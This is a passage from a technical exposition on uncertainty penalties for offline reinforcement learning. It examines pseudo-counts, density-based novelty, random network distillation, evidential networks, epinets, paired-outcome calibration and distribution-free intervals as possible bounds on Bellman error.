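The spread of dropout's predictions can stay nearly constant where data are missing, which is where a penalty matters most. Novelty scores avoid this problem by directly measuring how much an input differs from the recorded data. Three common kinds are based on the input's probability under a model of the data, a network's error on an artificial prediction task, or the input's distance from the data in a trained network's internal representation.

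Many of these scores come from research on exploration, where a learner receives a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Offline learning uses the score as a penalty instead. A score that is too low does more harm in this setting, because the learner cannot visit the state to correct the mistake.

### Counts from a density model

A density model assigns a probability to each state, given the states recorded so far. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, used such a model to define a pseudo-count, a substitute for the number of visits in problems where states rarely recur. Let ρ be the model's probability for a state x, and let ρ′ be its probability for x after training on one more occurrence of x. If the model were a table of frequencies with N̂ visits to x among n̂ records, these would be

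ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1).

The first equation gives n̂ = N̂/ρ. Substituting this into the second and solving for N̂ gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If a state accounts for 9 of 99 records, ρ is 9/99 and ρ′ is 10/100. The numerator is then 0.0818 and the denominator 0.0091, so N̂ is 9, the true number of visits. The pseudo-count is large when one more observation hardly changes the probability the model assigns to the state. The formula applies to any density model that raises the probability of a state after seeing it.

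The advantage of pseudo-counts over real counts is that a state can have a positive pseudo-count without being visited. Suppose a model does not distinguish two states, A and B, so it pools their records and splits the total probability equally between them. The log has 99 records, of which 18 are of A and none are of B. The probability of B is 9/99, and one observation of B would raise it to 9.5/100, so B has a pseudo-count of 20. On the 64-state grid with γ = 0.9, Hoeffding's inequality gives a penalty of 4.8 for 20 records. That penalty may be large enough if B behaves like A, but the log has no records of B to confirm this, and the error at B can be as large as 10.

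The size of a pseudo-count also depends on how fast the model learns. Suppose a model moves each probability a fraction α of the way towards the latest observation. With α = 1/n after n records, its probabilities equal the observed frequencies, and a state that makes up 1% of a million records has a pseudo-count of 10,000. With α = n^(−2/3), an example that Bellemare and colleagues analyse, the same state has a pseudo-count of about 100. With α = 0.1/n, the pseudo-count is eventually ten times the real count, which makes a penalty based on it about three times too small. The model's probabilities converge to the true frequencies in all three cases, so a model can estimate density accurately and still give the wrong count.

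How fast a neural density model learns depends on its training settings. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) applies the idea to PixelCNN, one such model for images, and points out that the theory requires the model's rate of learning to decay over time.

Bellemare and colleagues tested a simpler density model on the video game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road. By the end of the test, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top of the screen 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts ranked the two positions correctly, but they were only a fraction of the real counts, and the ratio between them was different. That is accurate enough for an exploration bonus, whose multiplier the researchers tuned anyway. They were confident that pseudo-counts would lead to proofs for problems too large for tables. Four years later, Bellemare co-wrote the paper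 that describes counts as meaningless for networks.

### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

A simpler use of a density model is to treat any input with a low density as unfamiliar. This often fails on images. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) note in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that several research groups trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that the models did not identify pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as unfamiliar.

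Foreign images can have a higher density than the training images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that in the training data each number follows an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-density is highest at the centre, where every number is 0, and falls by half the squared distance from there. A typical training image has a squared distance of about 3,072, so an image of all zeros has a log-density about 1,536 higher, although the training data contain nothing like it. A typicality test would catch this image because it flags any input whose log-density is far above or below the average.

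Le Lan and Dinh show that both tests have a deeper problem, which remains even if the density model is perfect. A density measures probability per unit of volume, so it changes when the same inputs are described by different numbers. For example, a wind turbine's log might contain wind speeds v between 0 and 1 with density 2v. An engineer could instead record v², which is proportional to the kinetic energy of the air, or v³, which is proportional to the power in the wind. The new density is 2v divided by the rate at which the new quantity changes with v.

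| Wind speed | Density if the log records v | Density if it records v² | Density if it records v³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.74 |

Light wind looks unusual in the first case and ordinary in the last, while with v² every wind speed looks equally ordinary. The three logs contain the same information.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, an invertible relabelling can give the points any positive densities. In two or more dimensions, a relabelling can swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the distribution unchanged. Their proofs cover continuous inputs, but they point to a similar problem for discrete inputs, where someone has to decide which inputs count as the same.

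One remedy is to divide the density by a second, background density. Changing the input coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point, so their ratio stays the same. But choosing the background density amounts to guessing what unfamiliar inputs look like.

Pseudo-counts largely avoid the problem for the same reason. When ρ′ is small, N̂ is close to 1/(ρ′/ρ − 1), which depends only on the ratio of the density after the extra observation to the density before it. Translating a single model into the new coordinates leaves this ratio unchanged. But a network trained afresh on v³ instead of v is a different model and may generalise differently.

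### Imitating a random network

Density models are hard to run at the scale of modern reinforcement learning. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) proposed a novelty score that needs only two ordinary networks. One, the target g, has fixed random weights. The other, the predictor u, learns to reproduce g's outputs at the recorded inputs. The score at x is the squared difference between u(x) and g(x), which tends to be small near the recorded inputs and larger elsewhere.

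Earlier methods used the error in predicting the next observation. Burda and colleagues list four causes of such errors: too little similar data, randomness in what the network has to predict, a network that cannot represent the answer, and training that fails to find the best fit. Randomness leads to what they call the noisy-TV problem, in which a learner rewarded for prediction errors keeps watching a screen of static. Distillation removes this cause because g(x) is a deterministic function of x. It also removes the third cause because the designer can give u the same architecture as g.

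The rewards and next states in a log are random, and a value network may be unable to represent the true update. Both add to the Bellman error, and the distillation score excludes them by design. Excluding them helps exploration but makes the score less suitable as a bound on that error.

Since g is a network of the same kind as the predictor, training could in principle find a predictor that matches g everywhere, and even new inputs would then score zero. Burda and colleagues tested for this with handwritten digits. They trained predictors on many images of 0 and a varying number of images of another digit, then measured the error on new images of that other digit. The error fell as the number of training images of that digit rose, so the predictors had not learned to match g everywhere.

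*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes two serious drawbacks of the method. It requires a suitable initialisation of the random network, and the score fades over time as the predictor generalises. Burda and colleagues also found the scale hard to control. If the inputs are not normalised, g's outputs may barely vary and so carry little information about the input. The size of the scores also differed between environments and during training, so Burda's team divided the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its returns. This keeps bonuses comparable but discards their absolute size, which a bound requires.

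### What the distillation error equals

In the infinite-width limit, the distillation error has an exact interpretation. Let e₀ = u₀ − g be the difference between the two networks before training. Zanger, Wu and colleagues show that after training the difference at x is

u(x) − g(x) = e₀(x) − w(x)·e₀(X),

where X is the set of recorded inputs and w(x) contains the same record weights as in the formula for ensembles. Each member of an ensemble deviates from the ensemble mean by the same expression, with its initial function f₀ in place of e₀. Since e₀ is the difference of two independent random functions, it has twice the variance of f₀. Hence

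½ × the expected value of (u(x) − g(x))² = the ensemble variance at x.

In the earlier example with one record, where the ensemble variance was 0.36, the expected squared distillation error is 0.72. The two networks usually have several outputs, and the score averages the squared error over them. With K outputs, half this average has the same distribution as the variance measured from K + 1 separately trained networks.

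Besides infinite width, the result requires the ensemble members, the predictor and the target network to have the same architecture, independent starting weights from a standard normal distribution, and the weight scaling that keeps the kernel fixed. Training must run to convergence in infinitesimally small steps, each using the whole of a fixed dataset. In practice, training uses small batches and networks learn features. In an experiment with ten training points, Zanger and colleagues found that the gap between the distillation error and the ensemble variance shrank as the networks became wider.

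A different target makes the error match a Bayesian posterior by giving e₀ covariance Θ, the kernel that governs training. The predictor's initial function already supplies the part of Θ that comes from the last layer. Zanger and colleagues supply the rest with a target that multiplies the gradients of the predictor's initial output with respect to the earlier layers' weights by random numbers. The error then has the same variance as an ensemble with suitable random priors, Θ(x,x) − w(x)Θ(X,x), without being halved. Adding one output's error to a prediction of the posterior mean gives a random draw from the posterior.

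Both results equate one measure of uncertainty with another. Neither bounds the error of a value function, because the formulas don't include the rewards and values that a value network has to learn. Burda and colleagues had already observed that the score can be interpreted as the uncertainty in predicting a function that is zero everywhere.

*Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* justifies a similar scheme with a different guarantee. Its estimates never fall below the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm, and they converge to zero as data accumulate. But that posterior uncertainty can itself be too low if the prior is wrong, as it was for the engineer who assumed that machines rarely break.

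Like the ensemble variance, the prediction-error score is zero at every recorded input after full training, so it cannot distinguish an action pulled 10,000 times from one pulled once. Pseudo-counts from a table of frequencies can distinguish them because they equal the real counts.

### Distances in learned features

Distances between raw images are a poor guide to how similar two situations are. A trained network converts its input into features that reflect the task, and several methods measure novelty in those features. They need only one network and one pass per input. Gillis and Trappenberg list the following:

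- DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) learns a central point for each class and scores an input by its distance from these points.
- SNGP (spectral-normalized Gaussian process) uses a Gaussian process as the output layer, so its variance can grow with distance from the data.
- DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) fits a probability density to the features of the training inputs.

Gillis and Trappenberg place DUQ and DDU in the top tier for detecting foreign inputs, with far fewer computing resources than an ensemble needs. Their ratings mainly concern classification. A value network has no classes for DUQ to use, but the other two approaches carry over more directly. With a linear last layer, the Gaussian process gives a standard deviation proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where φ is the vector of features. This has the same form as the valid penalty for linear problems, but the proof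 that the penalty is valid does not cover features learned from the data.

These methods can also fail because of feature collapse, in which a network maps different inputs to the same features. Suppose a machine's log records its load and vibration. Vibration stayed low throughout and had no effect on the rewards, so the network learned to ignore it. A state with ten times the usual vibration then has the same features as a normal state, so its measured distance from the data is zero even if the machine is about to fail.

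SNGP uses spectral normalisation to limit how much each layer can stretch its input. In a residual network, each layer outputs its input x plus a correction h(x). If h changes by at most half as much as x does, the layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, so different inputs can't collapse into one. But over 20 such layers, the combined factor can be anywhere from about one millionth to 3,300, so the guarantee only loosely constrains how far apart the features will be.

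If preserving distances forces the features to reflect every difference between inputs, a machine with a newly painted casing may look unfamiliar even though the paint does not affect its value. The designer needs features that keep every difference that affects the value of some policy and drop the rest, but the data may not show which differences those are. Le Lan and Dinh's argument also applies to scores that fit a density to the features, and they point out that it holds even for a representation that contains only information relevant to the task.

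### Where novelty and error diverge

Even with the same reward function, a familiar input can have a large error and a new one can have none. For example, suppose a control panel has 20 switches, and the only decision is which of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings to choose. The reward is 1 if the number of switches that are on is even, and 0 if it is odd.

One log contains a random half of the settings, once each. Each missing setting differs by one switch from 20 others, about ten of which are in the log, so no new setting could be closer to the data. A random network's output usually changes only a little when one of its 20 inputs changes, so the distillation error at a missing setting is likely to be small. But changing one switch always changes the reward, so a value network that predicts the average of the nearest records predicts 0 where the reward is 1, and vice versa. Its error at nearly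 every missing setting is 1, the largest possible in this task.

Another log contains only 21 settings, one for each possible number of switches that are on. The other 1,048,555 settings have a count of zero, and many of them differ from every recorded setting in several switches. Suppose the designer knows that the switches are interchangeable and gives the value network only the number that are on. The 21 records then determine the reward of every setting, and the error is zero everywhere. A penalty for novelty would still rule out about half a million settings that are certain to earn a reward of 1.

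The designer could fix this by giving the scoring method the same summary of the input, so that every setting counts as familiar, which is correct here. But if one of the switches cut off the power, the score would still be zero everywhere, while some settings would have an error of 1. Relating novelty to error requires an assumption about how the value function varies between inputs, such as a symmetry or a limit on its kernel norm, and a novelty score does not include one.

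### Keeping an offline policy near the data

Offline algorithms can use a novelty score b(s,a) as a penalty. The designer first computes it from the recorded state-action pairs and then keeps it fixed. It must cover actions as well as states, because an unrecorded action in a familiar state is just as dangerous as an unfamiliar state. For a record with reward r and next state s′, in which the policy takes action a′, the target for the value network becomes

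r + γ × [ Q(s′,a′) − c × b(s′,a′) ],

where Q is the current value estimate and c is a constant. The policy is then trained to choose actions for which Q − c × b is high. Repeated updating adds up the penalties along the policy's path, as pessimistic value iteration does with a valid u, so the policy avoids both unfamiliar actions and actions that lead to unfamiliar states later. With no theory to set c, the designer has to tune it.

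This penalty can be far less restrictive than the proximal penalty on departing from the data-collecting policy. Suppose a log has a million records of one state, and 1% of them are of a certain action. A policy that always takes this action shifts 99% of the probability from other actions to this one, so at γ = 0.9 the proximal penalty for each visit is 99. But the action has 10,000 records, so the count-based penalty on the 64-state grid is only 0.21. A good novelty score would also be low for this action, because it depends on how much data there is, not on how often the data-collecting policy chose other actions.

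A score for the current state-action alone can miss uncertainty about what follows. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, call such scores myopic and change the distillation task so that the error includes later steps. The random network g now plays the part of a value function. The method computes the artificial reward that would make g correct,

g(s,a) − γ × g(s′,a′),

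and trains the predictor u on this reward with ordinary value updates. If the data cover everything the policy does, u can recover g.

Suppose instead that a log records one action in s₁, which leads to s₂, and one in s₂, which leads to s₃. The policy being evaluated takes an unrecorded action in s₃. For that action, u keeps its initial value, which differs from g by, say, 1. Each update carries γ times the difference back one step, so with γ = 0.9, u differs from g by 0.9 at s₂ and 0.81 at s₁. Plain distillation, by contrast, gives a table entry for s₁ a score of zero because the log records it.

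In the infinite-width limit, half the expected squared error of this method equals the variance of an ensemble of value networks with independent targets, so this quantity does not bound the value error either. The paper also says that the exact relationship between ensemble variance and bounds built from local penalties remains open.

Zanger and colleagues tested the method on a simulated task in which an agent must go to a door of a given colour. The logged data came from an expert that always failed in certain situations, such as when the door was on the north wall. The agent could reject some colours before starting, so a good uncertainty estimate would lead it to reject those for which its policy departed from the data. The method did about as well as an ensemble of 35 networks. An agent based on plain distillation did worse than one that rejected colours at random, but adding a prior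 to its uncertainty estimate brought it close to the larger ensembles. The test measured how well the agents chose which tasks to avoid and did not check whether the uncertainty exceeded the error.

### The checklist applied to novelty scores

None of the three kinds of score is an upper bound on the Bellman error, and most are not in units of value. A pseudo-count is a number of visits, a distillation error is in the squared units of an arbitrary network's output, and a feature distance depends on how the network scales its features. Hoeffding's inequality can convert a pseudo-count into a penalty if it counts actual visits and the estimate is an average of the records for that state-action pair. State B meets neither condition, because a density model that generalises gives it a pseudo-count of 20 although it has no records to average.

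The only stated probability comes from that tabular special case. As with ensembles, the probabilities in the distillation theorems are over initial weights, not datasets. Without a bound at a single state-action pair, there is nothing to extend to all pairs at once.

Fitting the value function to the same data is less of a problem for scores computed from the inputs alone. Pseudo-counts and distillation errors do not use the recorded rewards, so a run of lucky rewards cannot make them smaller. However, the multiplier c still has to be large enough for the algorithm's final value function, which does depend on those rewards.

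These scores are usually small enough to be useful, and they can distinguish well-covered actions from unfamiliar ones. But the distillation error can be too small. For the machine whose log contains no breakdowns, it would be zero after full training.

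## Training a network to report its own uncertainty

Ensembles need several networks, and most novelty scores need a separate model or training task. It would be simpler to give one network a few extra outputs for its own epistemic uncertainty and train everything together. Those outputs are difficult to train because each record contains an outcome but not how uncertain a prediction of that outcome should have been.

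### Evidential networks

Where an ordinary network might predict the probability q that a machine breaks down, an evidential network outputs a distribution over q, usually a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Its mean is a/(a+b), and it gets narrower as a + b grows. Beta(1, 1) treats all values of q as equally likely. Someone who starts there and sees ten runs without a breakdown should end with Beta(1, 11), so a + b behaves like a count of observations. The Dirichlet distribution generalises the beta to more than two outcomes. For real-valued quantities such as policy values, the network outputs four numbers that describe a distribution over the mean and variance of a normal distribution.

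A common training loss for a record with outcome y is

the average loss of q on y, over q drawn from the predicted distribution + λ × the KL divergence from the uniform distribution.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) explain in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* why the first term doesn't reward the network for expressing uncertainty. With squared error and an outcome of 0 or 1, the term equals (mean − y)² plus the variance of the predicted distribution. Any spread therefore increases it, and the best distribution is a spike at the best single estimate, whether the network was trained on ten records or ten million. The same is true of every convex loss. Only the second term keeps the distribution wide, and the designer chooses its weight λ.

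Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out the optimum for the logarithmic loss. If an outcome has frequency f at some input, the best distribution is

Beta(1 + f/λ, 1 + (1 − f)/λ).

The distribution does not depend on the number of records. It is the one a Bayesian with a uniform prior would hold after 1/λ observations. For a fair coin and λ = 0.1, its standard deviation is 0.14 however many flips are recorded, which is right for ten flips but about 900 times too large for ten million.

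This is enough to make pessimism fail in the problem with one good action among a thousand. With λ = 0.1 and separate outputs for each action, the good action has a mean of 0.908 and a standard deviation of 0.080. A bad action whose only pull gave a reward has a mean of 0.917 and a standard deviation of 0.077, so it scores higher whatever multiple of the standard deviation we subtract. Setting λ to 1/n for an action with n records would give the exact posterior, but we don't have that count in large state spaces.

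The simulations in the 2022 paper look less damaging. At λ = 0.1, the entropy of the best distribution for a fair coin fell from 7.4 after ten flips to 1.6 after 100,000, compared with about 10 for the uniform distribution. But these figures depend almost entirely on the number of flips divided by λ. Counting the penalty once for the whole dataset, rather than once per record as in the loss above, produces this pattern. The spread then shrinks with more data, though its size still depends on λ. Shen and colleagues also point out an error in the 2022 proofs, which take the entropy of a spike to be 0 when it is minus infinity. Their own theorem does not rely on that step.

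### Why a better loss does not help

Suppose a network takes a coin's serial number and reports the coin's probability of heads, with a standard deviation for its uncertainty about that probability. It is trained on a log of one flip of each coin in a large box. If every coin in the box is fair, the network should report 0.5 for a new coin, with a standard deviation of 0. In a second box, each coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, and the serial number gives no clue which. A new coin's probability of heads is then either 0 or 1, so the network should report a mean of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Both logs are lists of serial numbers with heads and tails in random order, so no loss calculated from them can train the network to give different outputs for the two boxes.

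For any loss function, the expected loss of a given output on a single outcome depends only on the average probability of each possible outcome. Two states of knowledge with the same averages therefore have the same best output, so no loss on single outcomes can always make the correct distribution the unique optimum.

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) aim to prove the stronger result that, in classification and under certain conditions, the correct distribution cannot even tie for best. This seems too strong, because the squared error of the mean prediction meets one set of their conditions and produces such a tie. But that loss ignores the distribution's spread, so it doesn't help a network learn the spread. Bengs et al. conclude that learning at this level needs a prior, which then influences how much uncertainty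 the method reports.

Real datasets are less extreme than the boxes because similar inputs often have similar outcome probabilities. But that similarity is an assumption about the world that isn't built into the loss.

### Tests of evidential networks, and the case for them

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared evidential networks with a reference measured from ordinary networks. They generated 100 training sets from the same source, trained an ordinary network on each, and recorded how much the predictions varied. They also trained evidential networks of the same design on 100, 500 or 1,000 records. Inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of a positive outcome followed a smooth curve between 0.5 and 0.9.

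Without the λ term, the evidential intervals were far too narrow. With λ = 0.01 they were wider but still differed substantially from the reference, especially for inputs above 0.5, where there were no data. Values of λ up to 0.5 did not significantly change this. Some evidential methods calculate the loss from the mean prediction alone, so Beta(1, 1) and Beta(100, 100) have the same loss for a fair coin. When Jürgens and colleagues trained such a network 40 times on the same 1,000 records, the fitted parameters varied widely, although adding a λ term made them more stable.

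The reference distribution shows how much predictions vary between datasets but leaves out any error that all 100 networks share, so matching it would not have produced an error bound either.

On real data, Shen and colleagues found that the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant as the training set grew, as their formula predicts, even though accuracy improved. They also found that smaller values of λ always improved the detection of unfamiliar images, and they argue that evidential networks are better understood as novelty detectors.

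Supporters of these methods point out that they need little computation and are good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The critics accept those results, and Shen and colleagues still recommend evidential networks for detection. But detection requires only that unfamiliar inputs score higher than familiar ones, as Jürgens and colleagues note, and that is not enough to bound the value of a policy.

Much of the later work modifies the methods. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) lists several revisions of evidential regression, including new regularisers, and Gillis and Trappenberg list a 2025 version with a more flexible distribution than the Dirichlet. The problem of the two boxes arises for distributions of any shape, so a more flexible one can't solve it. Shen and colleagues instead propose training many networks on random subsets of the data, then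 training one evidential network to reproduce the variation among them. The reported uncertainty then falls as data accumulate, but it is the spread of an ensemble, which can be far smaller than the error.

### Epinets

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduces a network with a second input z, drawn at random and unrelated to the data. How much the output changes with z represents epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble is a special case in which z selects one of the members. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes reinforcement learning agents that use this idea.

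An epinet is a small network that adds this dependence on z to an existing one:

output(x, z) = base(x) + learned(features of x, z) + prior(features of x, z).

The base can be a large pretrained network with frozen weights, and each prediction needs only one pass through it, however many values of z we try. The prior part has fixed random weights and plays the same role as the random prior functions in an ensemble.

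Osband and colleagues judge epinets by how well they predict several labels at once. Suppose half the people shown a drawing say "rabbit" and half say "duck". Two people's answers are independent and agree half the time. If instead everyone would give the same answer but the network has not learned which, the two answers always agree. A network that outputs only "50% rabbit" does not distinguish these cases. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an epinet predicted sets of labels better than an ensemble of 100 networks while using fewer parameters than two of those networks.

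However, epinets normally train on single labels, so they would give the same answer for both boxes of coins. Their spread comes from the prior part, whose scale the designer chooses. Osband and colleagues prove that an epinet can reproduce the exact Bayesian posterior, but only for linear functions with normal noise. The designer must also know the noise level and the prior variance, and add suitable random noise to the targets.

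### Learning from pairs of outcomes

Flipping each coin twice solves the problem of the two boxes. Both flips are heads a quarter of the time in the fair box and half the time in the mixed one. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use this to measure how far a prediction is from the truth. They train a model on two independent outcomes per input. Let m be its predicted probability of heads on one flip, and h its predicted probability of heads on both. The estimate of epistemic variance is

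v = h − m².

This difference is 0 for the fair box and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the mixed one. It also equals m times the increase in the predicted chance of heads after the model sees one head. Johnson and colleagues compare the model to a student who peeks at a classmate's answer. Peeking helps only if the student did not already know the answer.

The guarantee assumes that the pair model is calibrated, meaning that among all inputs that receive the same prediction, each pair of outcomes occurs as often as predicted. Then, if p is the true probability of heads for an input, the average of (m − p)² over those inputs is exactly v. So |m − p| is at least √(v/β) for at most a fraction β of them. With v = 0.0005 and β = 0.05, at least 95% of these coins have a true probability within 0.1 of m.

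The bound therefore applies to the gap between the predicted and true outcome probabilities for an input drawn at random. It does not apply to each input separately, and it does not identify which 5% of the coins may have a larger gap.

Training does not ensure calibration, so Johnson and colleagues prove a second result that does not require it. It applies to outcomes y₁ and y₂ that are each 0 or 1, and uses a held-out set of pairs. The key is the product of the two prediction errors, which on average equals

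(y₁ − m)(y₂ − m) → (p − m)².

The noise in the two outcomes is independent, so it averages out of the product (y₁ − m)(y₂ − m), leaving (p − m)². A single squared error, (y₁ − m)², averages (p − m)² + p(1 − p), and no amount of such data can separate the two terms without further assumptions. The products can be used to calculate how much to enlarge v, however poor it is, to obtain a valid interval for a random input. This takes many pairs. With a million pairs, a floor of 0.0004 on v as in the paper's illustration, and Hoeffding's inequality, the interval at β = 0.05 extends at least about 0.25 either side of the prediction. Other inequalities can give a narrower interval.

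Johnson and colleagues tested the calibrated version on photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. It had to predict what share of people would choose each label, so the researchers could compare the predicted variance with the actual squared error. In a harder test, they added classes and scrambled the centre of each image.

| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
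|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pair prediction (best version) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error almost tripled in the harder version, while its predicted variance did not change. Pair prediction was nearly exact in both versions. These results are averages over images like those in training.

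*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the approach to k outcomes per input. The method guarantees that the estimated aleatoric uncertainty for a given prediction matches the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over the inputs that receive that prediction. Any k above 1 still requires several independent labels per input, and the amount of data needed grows with the number of classes to the power k. With ten classes, going from two labels per input to five multiplies that factor by 1,000.

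### Two next states from one state-action

The same product would measure a Bellman error. For a fixed value function V, let Y be the reward plus γ times V at the next state. The true Bellman update at a state-action pair is the average of Y, and f is an estimate of it. Two next states sampled independently from that pair give outcomes Y₁ and Y₂, and the average of (Y₁ − f)(Y₂ − f) is exactly the squared Bellman error.

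For the machine with γ = 0.9 and a true value of 5.26, Y is 5.74 if the machine keeps working and 1 if it breaks. The estimate from the log without breakdowns is f = 5.74. The product of the two errors is then zero unless both runs end in a breakdown, which happens in one of 100 pairs on average and gives 4.74² = 22.4. The average product is 0.224, and its square root is the Bellman error of 0.47. With single outcomes, the average squared error is 2.24, but even a perfect estimate would score 2.02 because breakdowns are random.

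A simulator can supply such pairs, since one can reset it to the same state, repeat the action and draw new random numbers. But someone with an accurate simulator can usually run the policy in it and measure the policy's value directly. A log contains such pairs only where the same action was taken in the same state more than once, which is rare in a large state space.

Pairs would also fail to meet the third requirement for an uncertainty quantifier, because an average over recorded state-actions does not bound the error at every one. A policy chosen for its high estimated value may mainly visit the few state-actions where the interval fails.

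Making up the missing pairs from similar state-actions can hide the error. Suppose two neighbouring states have true updates of 4 and 6, and the network predicts 5 for both. Each prediction is off by 1, but the product of the two errors averages −1, which looks like no error. Pairing different coins from the mixed box fails in the same way, because their flips are independent and the estimated variance is therefore zero.

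## Penalties with a proof, and the assumptions they need

The true Bellman update is a conditional mean, the average outcome given a state and an action. Bounding the Bellman error therefore means finding an interval for that mean, a problem statisticians have studied outside reinforcement learning. Their results show what can be established from data alone and what also requires an assumption about the environment.

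### Intervals that assume nothing

At a state-action pair with no records, the true update could lie anywhere in its range, so without further assumptions only the full range is a valid interval. A weaker requirement is that the intervals be correct for 95% of new inputs from the same source as the data. Barber (2020) proves in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that even these intervals cannot become narrow if inputs never repeat.

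Barber considers outcomes that are 0 or 1, such as whether a machine breaks down. A procedure takes n independent records and a new input from the same source, and returns an interval for the probability of a 1 at that input. Whatever the source, the interval must contain the true probability at least 1 − α of the time, averaged over datasets and new inputs. If no single input has a positive probability, as with a continuous sensor reading, any interval that meets this requirement also contains the new outcome itself at least 1 − α of the time.

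The proof replaces the source with one we cannot tell apart from it using the data. It draws a list of M inputs from the source, flips a coin for each with that input's true probability, and keeps the result as a permanent label. In the new source, inputs come only from this list and always have the same label, so the true probability at each input is 0 or 1. If a procedure's guarantee needs no assumptions about the source, its intervals must cover these labels too. Samples of n records from the two sources look different only if some listed input is drawn twice, which has a probability of at most n²/M. With 10,000 records and a trillion listed inputs, that is one in 10,000, and M can be as large as we like. The intervals must therefore also cover fresh coin flips in the original source. The two boxes of coins showed the same difficulty for training losses, and this proof extends it to every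 possible method.

Intervals that have to cover coin flips are wide. If the true probability is the same number t at every input, with t between α and one half, their average length is at least

1 − α/(2t).

At α = 0.05 this limit is 0.95 for a fair coin. Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 0.1 whatever the temperature of its bearings, but nobody knows that temperature is irrelevant. The interval for the breakdown probability then has an average length of at least 0.75. With γ = 0.9 and a value of 5.26 for a working machine, the interval for the Bellman update is at least 3.55 wide on average, out of a possible 4.74. The limit does not depend on the number of records, so more data would not help. Nor does it help that the true function is constant. The limit falls to zero only as outcomes become predictable from the input.

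*Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) extends the result to any outcome with known upper and lower limits, including those in a Bellman update. It also covers inputs that sometimes repeat. Let M now be the number of distinct inputs that account for most of the probability. The intervals cannot shrink if M is much larger than n². If it is much smaller, they can, and the best possible width is proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). Knowing the exact input distribution does not help, because the proof relies only on what is unknown about the outcomes.

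Intervals can be narrow even when most state-actions have no record. With a million equally likely state-actions and 100,000 records, about 90% of the state-actions have no record, yet M^(1/4)/n^(1/2) is only 0.1. About 5,000 pairs of records share a state-action, and these pairs make the narrow intervals possible. Lee and Barber's procedure can start from any prediction, including a network's, and its result is valid however poor that prediction is. At the state-actions with at least two records, it compares the observed average with the prediction and subtracts the part of the squared gap that noise would explain. This gives an estimate of how wrong the prediction is on average.

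It is still not an uncertainty quantifier, because the interval may fail at a share α of the inputs, and an algorithm that looks for high values will tend to find those inputs. The interval also extends the same distance on either side of the prediction at every input, except where it reaches the end of the range. Subtracting the same amount everywhere leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

The obvious assumption to add is smoothness, meaning that the true function changes no faster than a rate known in advance. Averaging over nearby records then gives valid intervals. Barber gives their width as proportional to n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of records and d is the number of input dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the width takes 2¹², or 4,096, times as many records. Useful penalties for large problems need stronger assumptions.

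### Problems that are linear in known features

Jin and colleagues assume that the expected reward and the probability of each next state are both linear in d known features φ(s,a), with unknown weights. The true update of any value function V, whatever its shape, then equals φ·w for some vector w, because averaging V over the next states only adds up terms that are linear in φ.

Ridge regression estimates w. It minimises the squared error on the records plus λ times the squared length of the weights. Record i has features φᵢ and outcome yᵢ = φᵢ·w + eᵢ, where eᵢ is noise with mean zero. With Λ = λI + Σφᵢφᵢᵀ, the estimate is ŵ = Λ⁻¹Σφᵢyᵢ, and substituting for yᵢ gives

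ŵ − w = Λ⁻¹ ( Σφᵢeᵢ − λw ).

The error of the estimated update at a state-action is φ·(ŵ − w). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits it into two factors:

| φ·ŵ − φ·w | ≤ √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) × ( N + √λ ‖w‖ ), where N² = (Σφᵢeᵢ)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ (Σφᵢeᵢ).

The outcomes affect only the bracket, which is the same at every state-action because the state-action appears only in the square root. A single limit on the bracket therefore makes the bound hold at every state-action at once, without dividing the failure probability among them.

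Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give such a limit for learning a reward function. If outcomes lie between 0 and R and do not depend on a value function fitted to the same records, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bracket is at most

β = √λ ‖w‖ + R √( 2 ln(1/δ) + d ln(1 + n/(λd)) ).

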